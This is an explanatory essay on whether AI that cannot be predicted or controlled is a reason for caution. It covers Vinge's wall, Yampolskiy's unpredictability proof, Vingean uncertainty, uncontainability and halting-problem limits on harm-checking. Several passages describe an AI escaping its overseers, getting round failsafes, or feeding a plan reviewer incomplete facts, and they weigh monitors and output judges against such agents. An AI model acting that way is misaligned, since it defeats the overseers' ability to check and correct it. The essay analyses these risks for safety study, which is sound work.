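# Whether an AI we cannot predict or control is a reason for caution before building it

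## The argument and the terms it uses

The leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do any mental work a person can do, and then systems that can do more. Some historians, philosophers and computer scientists argue that nobody can predict what such a system would do or be sure of stopping it, and that this uncertainty is by itself a reason for caution. Most of them are concerned with superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans in practically every field. A few apply the same argument to machines of roughly human ability that can act and alter themselves without supervision.

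*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define "superintelligence" if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. The paper responds by citing the many leading experts who have signed a warning about extinction, but this hardly answers his question. A better answer is that the definition concerns performance, which we can judge without understanding how it is achieved, just as we can count a champion's wins without knowing how she finds her moves.

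In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can foresee what a sufficiently capable AI will do.
2. Neither testing nor mathematical proof will remove this ignorance before the AI exists.
3. Without foresight people cannot control the AI, where control means the ability to stop, correct or redirect a system while it still matters.
4. An outcome that nobody foresaw and nobody controls has a substantial chance of being very bad and irreversible.
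5. People therefore have a reason to hold back.

Few advocates state all five steps, and they emphasize different ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy relies mainly on steps 2 and 3. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks opinions about AI risk into their premises, reconstructs his case from a podcast interview. He argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more, and that an existential risk leaves no second chance to repair a mistake. He is denying that safety can be guaranteed permanently. Such a guarantee requires much more than control in the sense of step 3, since an operator who can stop a machine today controls it today, whatever may happen in a hundred years.

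*The Problem* (2024) rests mainly on step 4. It is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if companies build one with anything like present methods. This is a confident forecast, so they are not arguing from ignorance alone. One can accept MIRI's conclusion and still reject the argument from unpredictability.

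Opponents reply that every powerful agent is unpredictable, including people and governments, so the same reasoning would rule out far more than AI. They add that people often keep control of things they cannot predict, and that uncertainty about an outcome is not evidence that it will be bad.

### How a model comes to behave in ways nobody wrote

Part of the case for step 1 comes from how developers make these systems. The programmer of an ordinary program, such as one for payroll, specifies what it should do in each case, and if an employee gets the wrong pay, the programmer can search for the faulty line. A modern AI model has no such lines to search. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit, describes how developers make a model in stages.

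The model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Information passes from layer to layer through connections between the units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of a text. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers do not specify which features the network should detect. In a network for images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper layers to faces, because detecting those features reduced the errors.

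Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a scoring process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. The scores may come from human judges or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Finally, engineers connect the model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools. The result is an AI agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little oversight.

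Developers choose the data, the network design and the scoring, and training sets the weights. Developers can inspect every weight, but they cannot simply read off how the model will respond to a request it has never met. A high score also doesn't show how the model achieved it, and two models that score equally well in training can behave differently on a case that training did not cover. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that researchers still understand models' inner workings poorly, and that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

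This shows that nobody specifies a model's behaviour in detail, which is a weaker claim than step 1. Nobody specifies a sheepdog's behaviour either, yet shepherds can predict it well enough to work with the dog. Researchers have to measure how far the same is true of AI, and the answer may differ between the models people can test today and a system far more capable than its makers.

### Vinge's wall and Bess's case for deferral

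The idea that prediction fails at a certain level of intelligence is older than these training methods. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vernor Vinge argued that technology would produce minds more intelligent than humans, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that extrapolation would stop working at that point. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had first noticed the problem in fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

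He argued by analogy. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He admitted that he had little to go on, and could point only to the rise of humankind as an analogy for what would happen a month or two after the event.

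Vinge also thought control would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought building strict rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. So he held something close to steps 1, 3 and 4, but he did not conclude step 5. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only hand them to somebody else, and that the most people could do was influence the starting conditions.

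*Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, an online appendix to the historian Michael Bess's book *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2015), argues for caution because such an AI would be unpredictable. Bess imagines a robot of human-level intelligence whose designers have given it human-like motives. It looks for ways to improve itself, finds several dozen upgrades and makes them. Now more intelligent, it repeats the process, and the third round takes about half as long as the first. Within weeks its designers no longer recognise it. Bess concludes that such beings would be "fundamentally unpredictable, at an ontological level". He means that more data about the machine would not solve the problem, because it keeps remaking itself and what it will become is not yet a fact that anyone could discover. He grants that the results could be wonderful, but people would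 learn what these beings are like only by creating them, and if things went badly that would be too late.

Bess responds to the suggestion of failsafes and built-in morality with a dilemma. If a machine lacks real autonomy, people can keep firm control of it, but its powers and usefulness stay limited. If it has real autonomy, it will sooner or later find a way around every failsafe and reinterpret every rule. He therefore invokes the precautionary principle and would defer building such machines indefinitely, until "we are completely certain that they would not prove harmful".

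The dilemma is overstated. Autonomy comes in degrees, and an agent that could get round a rule will not necessarily want to. Most autonomous people do not try to get round most of the rules they live under. Bess's later work is less absolute. *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (2022), a chapter of his book *Planet in Peril*, discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to build machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences and which are never fully certain what those preferences are. Bess describes this uncertainty as a device that gives ultimate control back to the human overseers. If it works, a machine can be both highly capable and correctable, which the earlier dilemma ruled out.

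Bess's ground for caution also shifted in the *Introduction* to the same book (Bess, 2022), where he compares dangerous technologies to a shady deal that pays the investor a million dollars if it succeeds and kills him and his family if it fails. A person might take the deal if the odds of failure were one in a trillion, but most would refuse at one in 20. For humanity, he thinks odds nearer one in a hundred than one in a trillion would justify "a special kind of caution", though he admits that nobody knows the odds with any precision. The comparison is persuasive once there is an estimate of the odds, but unpredictability alone does not provide one.

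### What might be predicted

"Unpredictable" can refer to at least four different things, and much of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

Unpredictability of actions, the narrowest kind, is the inability to say in advance which specific steps an agent will take. What writers on AI call Vinge's Principle is the claim that a less capable agent cannot foresee all the choices of a more capable one. Predictability of outcomes is the ability to say what result an agent will bring about without knowing its steps. For example, a customer who hands a parcel to a courier cannot name the streets the van will take, but she can say with some confidence where the parcel will be on Thursday.

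People who fear superintelligence often rely on this difference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of schools of thought, finds that they consider it impossible to predict precisely what would happen once a superintelligence had escaped control, yet tend to forecast that human life would not survive. These views are consistent if the uncertainty is about actions and the forecast is about outcomes. But if step 1 covers outcomes as well, its defenders can't justify confidence that the outcome will be bad, and step 4 needs some other support.

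A third kind of prediction concerns an agent's general traits, meaning what it will tend to do and what it can never do. Vinge himself made such predictions about what lay beyond his wall, including that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allows. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* preserves an early online debate about his essay, in which one contributor thought that people might draw simple conclusions about how such minds would behave, perhaps from principles of selection and evolution, even if they could not imagine the minds' thoughts. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), likewise finds the wall "not an entirely opaque" one, since no intelligence will prove that two and two make five or break the laws of physics. He also notes that the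 danger is awkward to argue about, because any path to catastrophe that a person can describe in detail does not, by definition, require a superhuman mind. Nobody can therefore spell out the scenarios most specific to superintelligence.

It is also hard to predict which abilities AI will develop and when. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, describes more than a decade in which progress was faster than experts expected. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the set's release in November 2024. Unpredictable progress in the field affects how much time people will have to prepare, but it has little bearing on whether they could control the finished system. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress can also partly correct their error by expecting abilities sooner.

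### What holding back may mean

The "caution" in the conclusion can be interpreted just as broadly. Its mildest form is more testing before release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing risks as their models grow more capable. Such a plan need not delay a model that passes its tests.

Proposals to slow or temporarily stop development go further, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, contains both. Its signatories endorsed OpenAI's earlier suggestion that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. They also asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Unpredictability was one of their stated reasons. As Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds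 of signatories in open letter* recounts, they wrote of digital minds that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control", but they did not ask for an end to AI development. In 2026, others renewed the call for a slowdown.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contemplates a halt of perhaps decades, starting before any system can automate AI research, arguing that humanity could not recover from a failure with superintelligence. The most extreme position is never to build it at all. Bess speaks of deferral, but his position is nearly the same, because he would require complete certainty before going ahead, and no one has ever been completely certain that a major invention would do no harm.

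These proposals depend on different versions of the earlier steps. More testing is worthwhile only if step 2 is at least partly false, because otherwise the tests could reveal nothing about the danger. A pause makes sense if people can learn something useful during it without first building the dangerous system. Someone who proposes to wait twenty years and then decide must believe that the ignorance can be overcome. Taken literally, Bess's remark that we can find out what such beings are like only by creating them means that a pause could not teach us this, and that we must either build them without knowing or not build them.

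Vinge's objection that a ban lets a rival get the technology first is strongest against caution by one country or company alone. Bess rejects the fatalism behind it, pointing out that passenger jets fly no faster today than in the 1960s, although engineers have long known how to build supersonic airliners. The example shows that a feasible technology can go largely unused, but it is a weaker guide to AI, because airlines gave up speed when it cost too much, whereas the companies and governments pursuing AI expect to gain from it. Any lasting halt would have to change those incentives or commit the competitors to stopping together. To support such a commitment, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes methods for locating the world's existing AI chips and monitoring them.

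## Why the moves of a more capable agent cannot be foreseen

*Vinge's Law*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, states that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, drew this rule from Vinge's difficulties with fiction. To know how a much smarter character would think, an author would have to be that smart too.

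Vinge's Principle is the same idea outside fiction, and its usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a spectator could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, she could make those moves in her own games and play as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves. Its programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves in order to build a machine that played better than they did.

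Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim that a more capable agent's moves cannot be foreseen to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without the help of a machine. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* points out that knowing the agent's goal does not remove the difficulty. Everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win, but that was not enough to predict its exact moves.

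### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this reasoning into a proof about superintelligence. What he set out to show is that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions such a system will take, even knowing its final goals. He assumed the opposite and derived a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
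2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

Line 3 follows only if "accurately" in line 1 means that the person gets every decision right, or so many that she matches the machine's performance. The proof therefore excludes only a perfect or nearly perfect record. Someone could still foresee most of the decisions and miss the important ones. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and he expects the limit to matter most for superintelligence in unfamiliar domains. The proof does not establish how low the limit is.

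Chess gives some idea of how well a weaker player can predict a stronger one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared chess engines' choices with the moves people had made in the same positions. A strong version of Leela, a neural network engine, chose the human's move about 40% of the time, whether the player was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, a range from near-beginners to good amateurs. The study aimed to predict people's moves, but the same figure can be used to estimate how well people would predict Leela's. An amateur who guessed that Leela would play the move he would choose himself would be right about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random guess among 30 legal moves.

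An amateur who predicts 40% of Leela's moves does far better than chance, but he would rarely foresee a long sequence. If each guess had an independent 40% chance of being right, he would predict ten moves in a row about once in ten thousand attempts. Leela's whole advantage over him also comes from the other 60%, where they choose different moves, so he could predict well on average and still miss every decision that matters.

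### More time, another machine and easier choices

A reader's comment under Arbital's article objects that a person with enough paper could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its move exactly. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so someone who needed a minute for each would take about 190 years to reproduce one second of its search. Still, that person would eventually make the same decision without being as good at chess in any ordinary sense, and line 3 of the proof would fail.

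Adding a time limit repairs the proof. If "smarter" means making better decisions in the time available, then a person who could predict every one of the machine's decisions within that time would be as smart as the machine, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is smarter. The repaired proof covers only predictions made in time to be useful. Those are the ones that matter for caution, but the proof leaves open what people could work out about an agent that had to wait for them.

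A more practical way to predict a program's moves is to use another machine. A second copy of a chess program, given the same position and settings, will normally return the same move, so its owner can learn the move without being able to find it herself. This doesn't refute the proof, which concerns what a person can do unaided. The method is also less useful outside chess, because the copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, and the inputs to an agent working in the world depend on how other people react to it. Many AI models also choose their outputs partly at random. A weaker program can't replace the copy, because if it predicted every move of a stronger program, it would play just as well. The helper therefore has to be about as capable as the system it predicts, so its users have the same difficulty predicting the helper.

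The principle fails in simple games. An adult who knows the best play at tic-tac-toe can't lose to any opponent, however intelligent, because no better strategy exists. AISafety.info calls a domain "rich" if it has too many possible strategies for us to find the best ones, as in chess, or if its known rules don't let us set firm limits on what someone could achieve in it, as in geopolitics. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concedes that people can check a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it fully. Even in tic-tac-toe, a program with several equally good moves may pick any of them, so we can be sure of the result and still guess the move wrong.

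Few real situations limit the available actions the way the rules of chess limit moves. The online article *real is rich* describes other things a player in a real room can do, such as annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or switch pieces while nobody is looking. A guarantee about chess as defined by its rules therefore covers a real match only if something else prevents the players from acting outside those rules.

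Some choices take little skill, even in a rich domain. If a chess player leaves his queen undefended, a beginner can usually foresee that the engine will take it. If a superintelligence adds up a column of figures correctly, it will get the same total as a careful clerk. The definition of superintelligence doesn't require every decision to be beyond us, but we can't always tell beforehand which decisions are easy. Sometimes the engine leaves the queen alone because it has found a better move that the beginner did not see.

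### Same odds on the move, opposite odds on the winner

As with the courier, it can be easy to forecast the result of a chess game but hard to predict the moves. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, and his best guess at the next move would be the same for either of them. But he believes Kasparov is the better player and so expects him to win, a forecast that the game's result can test.

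Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a more capable agent's next action but more sure of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice faces Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves. He has no idea which is best, so he assigns each a probability of 5%. His probabilities are uninformative but calibrated, since over many such positions the moves he calls 5% likely will be played one time in 20. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities, so each of the 20 moves has a 5% chance of being chosen.

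The novice gives each of his opponent's 20 possible next moves a 5% chance, whether he is playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A novice can give two chess players the same odds on every move but different odds of winning. This seems inconsistent because the moves settle the result, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power who gave the same odds on every move would have to give the same odds of winning. A simpler game shows why the novice doesn't. A prize is behind one of 20 doors. One contestant knows which door it is, and another picks at random. An onlooker who doesn't know where the prize is thinks each contestant has a 5% chance of choosing any given door, but he gives the first contestant a 100% chance of winning and the second a 5% chance. His odds on the doors leave out the connection between the door a contestant chooses and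 the door with the prize.

Chess has no hidden information, and its rules determine which moves are good. But the novice can't do the computation, so the good moves are as hidden from him as the prize. He believes that Deep Blue's choice is connected to the good moves and that RandomBlue's isn't. If he could do the computation, he would see the good moves himself and would stop assigning a 5% probability to each of Deep Blue's possible bad moves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, makes the point more generally. A reasoner who already knew everything that follows from what he knows would know which policy an agent will follow if he knew that it will act rationally. Vingean uncertainty exists only for reasoners with limited computing power, which includes all of us.

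The novice can therefore put an odd move by RandomBlue down to a bad roll of the die and expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes an odd move, he should suspect that it is better than he thought.

A system doesn't need great intelligence for its results to be easier to predict than its actions. As a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected, anyone can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without being able to say when the heating will come on. The timing is hard to predict because the weather is, whereas Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict even for someone who can see the whole board. But both systems adjust their actions to reach a fixed result.

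*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the actions of smarter AIs will be harder to predict, but that it will be easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The novice can forecast the result of a chess game because he knows Deep Blue is trying to win, but people may have to infer a superintelligence's goals from its design or behaviour. A win in chess is also a win however the player gets there, while outside chess the route matters too. Yampolskiy argues that most of the paths to any desirable state are themselves undesirable or unsafe. He gives no way of counting paths, so "most" is a guess, but correctly predicting that an AI will finish its task doesn't tell us what it will damage on the way.

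The principle also applies to an AI that designs a more capable successor. The AI has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers did. *Embedded Agency* describes the aim as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to our goals without predicting its precise actions. The paper reports results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop at a "good enough" threshold.

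### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests that we can measure unpredictability with a quantity known as Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, developed it to study where people look when they watch videos. An observer starts with several hypotheses and gives each a probability, her prior beliefs. She then sees some data and revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, which gives her posterior beliefs. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

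surprise = sum over all hypotheses of (posterior × log₂(posterior ÷ prior))

Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". If the data leave her beliefs as they were, the surprise is zero.

Suppose the novice plays a hidden opponent, and thinks it equally likely to be Deep Blue or RandomBlue. The opponent makes a move. He had given that move 5% on either hypothesis, so it tells him nothing about which opponent he faces. His beliefs stay at 50% and 50%, and the Bayesian surprise is zero, although he had rated the move a 1-in-20 event. Then he loses the game. If he had thought that Deep Blue would beat him 99% of the time and RandomBlue 1% of the time, his beliefs move to 99% and 1%, and the surprise is

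0.99 × log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.92 wows.

Suppose a stronger player watches the same opening move. She thinks Deep Blue would choose it 40% of the time and RandomBlue 5% of the time. After seeing it, she assigns a probability of 8/9 to the player being Deep Blue, and her surprise is about 0.5 wows. She predicts Deep Blue much better than the novice does, but the move still surprises her more.

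Bayesian surprise measures how much an observer learns, and someone who understands very little may learn very little. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted agent. Random noise also shows that an observer can fail to predict something without learning from it. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, retell Itti and Baldi's example of a television that suddenly shows "snow". The first frames are very surprising because they reveal a fault. Later frames teach the viewer nothing more, although their pixels are still unpredictable. A better measure of failed prediction is what Zarcone and colleagues call surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer had given to what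 happened. The novice gives each of Deep Blue's moves a probability of 1/20, so each has a surprisal of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

Both measures start from a list of possibilities. The novice can list all 20 moves, but if an agent does something that none of the observer's hypotheses allowed for, Bayes' theorem gives no updated probabilities.

### Strategies we did not list and strategies we would not recognise

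Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that an agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't effectively imagine or search the options open to it. In the weak form, we fail to think of the agent's strategy but would see that it works if someone showed it to us. For example, a chess player who misses a forced checkmate in five moves can follow it once her opponent points it out.

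An agent is strongly uncontainable when it uses facts we don't have, so that we wouldn't expect its strategy to succeed even if we saw it in full. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He might think of running cold river water past the walls, but he wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even if somebody handed him the plans for one, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature.

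Reviewing an AI's plans before it acts can work well against a weakly uncontainable agent, since the reviewer only has to check a plan, not invent it. Against a strongly uncontainable agent, she may lack the facts to understand how a dangerous plan works, and approve it because she thinks it will do nothing. She could ask for those facts, but she would then depend on the agent to supply them honestly and completely.

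It is an open question whether any AI would be strongly uncontainable, and the answer could differ by domain. The online article *strong uncontainability* collects arguments on both sides. People of the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, though both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. Human psychology seems especially open, because it is complicated and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. On the other side, some domains are well understood. Chemists know enough about atoms to be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The article also treats the absence of visible aliens as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, since their absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

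The historical comparison is weaker for physics than for persuasion and politics. We now have a body of tested physical law, which the 10th century lacked, but no comparable laws of persuasion or politics. An AI that can talk to people therefore has more room for strategies we wouldn't recognise than one that can only propose chemical reactions for a chemist to check.

According to Arbital, even a system that is less competent than people overall can surprise them if it searches possibilities that they find hard to search. A program with no understanding of radio may test millions of random antenna shapes and settle on a crooked one that no engineer would have drawn. Arbital classes most anecdotes about surprising algorithms as cases of this kind.

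Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply to such a program, because the proof assumes a machine smarter than any person to reach its contradiction. The program is unpredictable because it searches so differently from people, which can happen at any level of ability. So even if a system is less capable than its developers, they may not be able to foresee what it will do.

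## What computability theory proves about checking an AI in advance

Even if people cannot foresee an AI's choices, they might hope to prove that none of them will be harmful. An AI is a computer program, its developers have a complete copy of it, and mathematicians can prove facts about programs without running them. Step 2 of the argument for caution is the claim that proof will not help in time. Defenders of this claim often cite computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer at all.

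### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to find a single method that can work out whether any given program will finish on any given input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or might never stop.

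Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a programmer has a perfect halting-checker. She can use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program as its input and runs the checker to see whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the checker outputs "halts", the contrary program loops forever. If the checker outputs "runs forever", the contrary program stops. When she gives the contrary program its own text, either output from the checker will be wrong, so the checker cannot be perfect. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel, which fails if an author looks up her own book and does the opposite.

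A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. Many cases may still be easy, like the countdown, and different methods may work for different groups of cases.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to properties that depend only on a program's outputs for each input, such as whether it ever outputs the letter X. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines. It applies to safety because safety depends on what a program does.

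### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI in a proof that had circulated since 2016. They imagine a checker that takes a program and its input and outputs TRUE if running the program on that input would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. A control program could then block everything that would do harm and allow the rest. They prove that no such checker can exist:

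1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, if that finishes, does something harmful.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody.
4. Run the harm-checker on HaltHarm. It outputs TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T doesn't.
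5. The harm-checker therefore solves the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, and it does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. The same limit has always applied to ordinary software, such as payroll programs, and even a superintelligence could not write a program that checks perfectly for harm.

The theorem is about all programs, but an engineer wants to know about the one she has written. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that many programs are predictable. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone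 app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, and that we reasonably use our phones anyway.

A checker can also be imperfect without being dangerous. Suppose it approves a program only if it finds a proof within a day that the program is harmless, and rejects everything else. If its definition of harm is right, it will never approve a harmful program. It will reject some harmless ones, and the theorem implies that no improvement will eliminate all of these mistakes. One example would be HaltHarm with a T that runs forever, though nobody can prove it does, and we could easily do without that program.

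Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence must be extremely hard to analyse because even tiny programs can be. They cite the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The task is to find which machine with a given number of internal states leaves the most symbols on the tape, counting only machines that eventually halt. No algorithm can do this for every number of states. When they wrote, mathematicians had the answer only for machines with fewer than five states, and an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. However, busy beavers are the hardest machines of their size to analyse, and size alone doesn't make a program hard to analyse. For example, a program that counts down from a billion passes through a billion states, but it is easy to see that it will stop.

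### Must a superintelligence be able to run any program?

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from all programs to a single AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, that the situations it meets may include any program as input, and that it has at least one harmful action available. A single fixed AI then raises the whole halting problem, because somebody could give it any program T and input I. The theorem would then be about the full range of situations the AI might meet.

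The ability to run any program is common. Laptops have it, apart from their limited memory, and Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser has it too. But the proof also requires that the AI actually run T for as long as it takes, and then do the harmful thing because T has finished. A clerk could work through T by hand, but most clerks would refuse to harm someone because it had finished.

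An AI could therefore run any program and still be provably harmless, if the result could never trigger a harmful action. Web browsers work on this principle. A web page can contain any program, but the browser gives that program no instruction for deleting the reader's files, so the browser's designers don't have to predict what each page will do. Attackers sometimes find bugs that let a program get around the browser's restrictions, but the designers can fix those bugs.

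CSER proposes the stricter remedy of building AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This would make AI agents much less useful, since they now write and run code as a normal part of their work. The browser's method would restrict them less, but it is harder to apply to an AI that talks to people. Deleting a file is a separate instruction that a designer can leave out, whereas harmful advice uses the same words as helpful advice. This serious problem comes from the difficulty of defining harm and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

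The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims more than the theorem proves. The theorem rules out a perfect forecast of harm, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop or correct a machine once it was running.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further still and conclude that misalignment is inevitable. Their preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a general AI will meet such statements and have to act on rules of thumb, with unpredictable results, and that any system of constraints people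 put around it will have the same kind of gaps.

Even if all this is true, an unpredictable choice isn't necessarily misaligned. An AI that can't prove a statement can report that it doesn't know. Rice's theorem doesn't help the argument either, because it applies only to properties that some programs have. Using it to show that alignment is undecidable therefore assumes that aligned programs exist, although they might all be too simple to be useful.

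Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider misalignment inevitable and propose running many AIs with different goals so that none dominates. They argue in a preprint that the chance of all the AIs turning harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. This requires the AIs to fail independently, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data by similar methods. A single harmful AI might also be enough to cause a catastrophe. In their experiment, which consisted of ten debates on ethical questions, openly available models changed their opinions under provocation more often than proprietary ones did. The experiment didn't test whether a variety of opinions prevents harm.

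### Building only machines that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check every possible AI. They conclude that engineers should build AIs only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties.

An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, its safety is decidable, since a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them. The method is useless in practice because an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values.

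Melo and colleagues' practical proposal is to filter the system's outputs through a second program, the judge, which examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any unacceptable one with a fixed output known to be acceptable. The system's outputs will then always meet the judge's criteria, and nobody has to predict what the network will produce. They admit that the hard part is writing the judge. If the AI's plans depend on facts that the judge's designers don't have, the judge may approve a dangerous plan, as a human reviewer might.

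The halting problem applies again to agents. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, describe a language model that repeatedly acts and observes the result until it outputs a signal to finish. Although each step halts, the loop may run forever. They would add a counter that forces the agent into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, which experts could inspect individually. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, which is so high that a million computers each performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 years to reach it.

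As they acknowledge, guaranteeing that a system halts makes its safety decidable but does not make it safe. An agent limited to a thousand steps can do irreversible damage on the third, and the consequences continue after it stops. Safety is also harder to preserve than halting when engineers combine components. A finite series of steps will halt if each step does, but it may cause harm even if each step is harmless on its own. One small payment from a bank account does no damage, but ten thousand of them may empty it, so the judge would have to assess the whole series as well as each payment.

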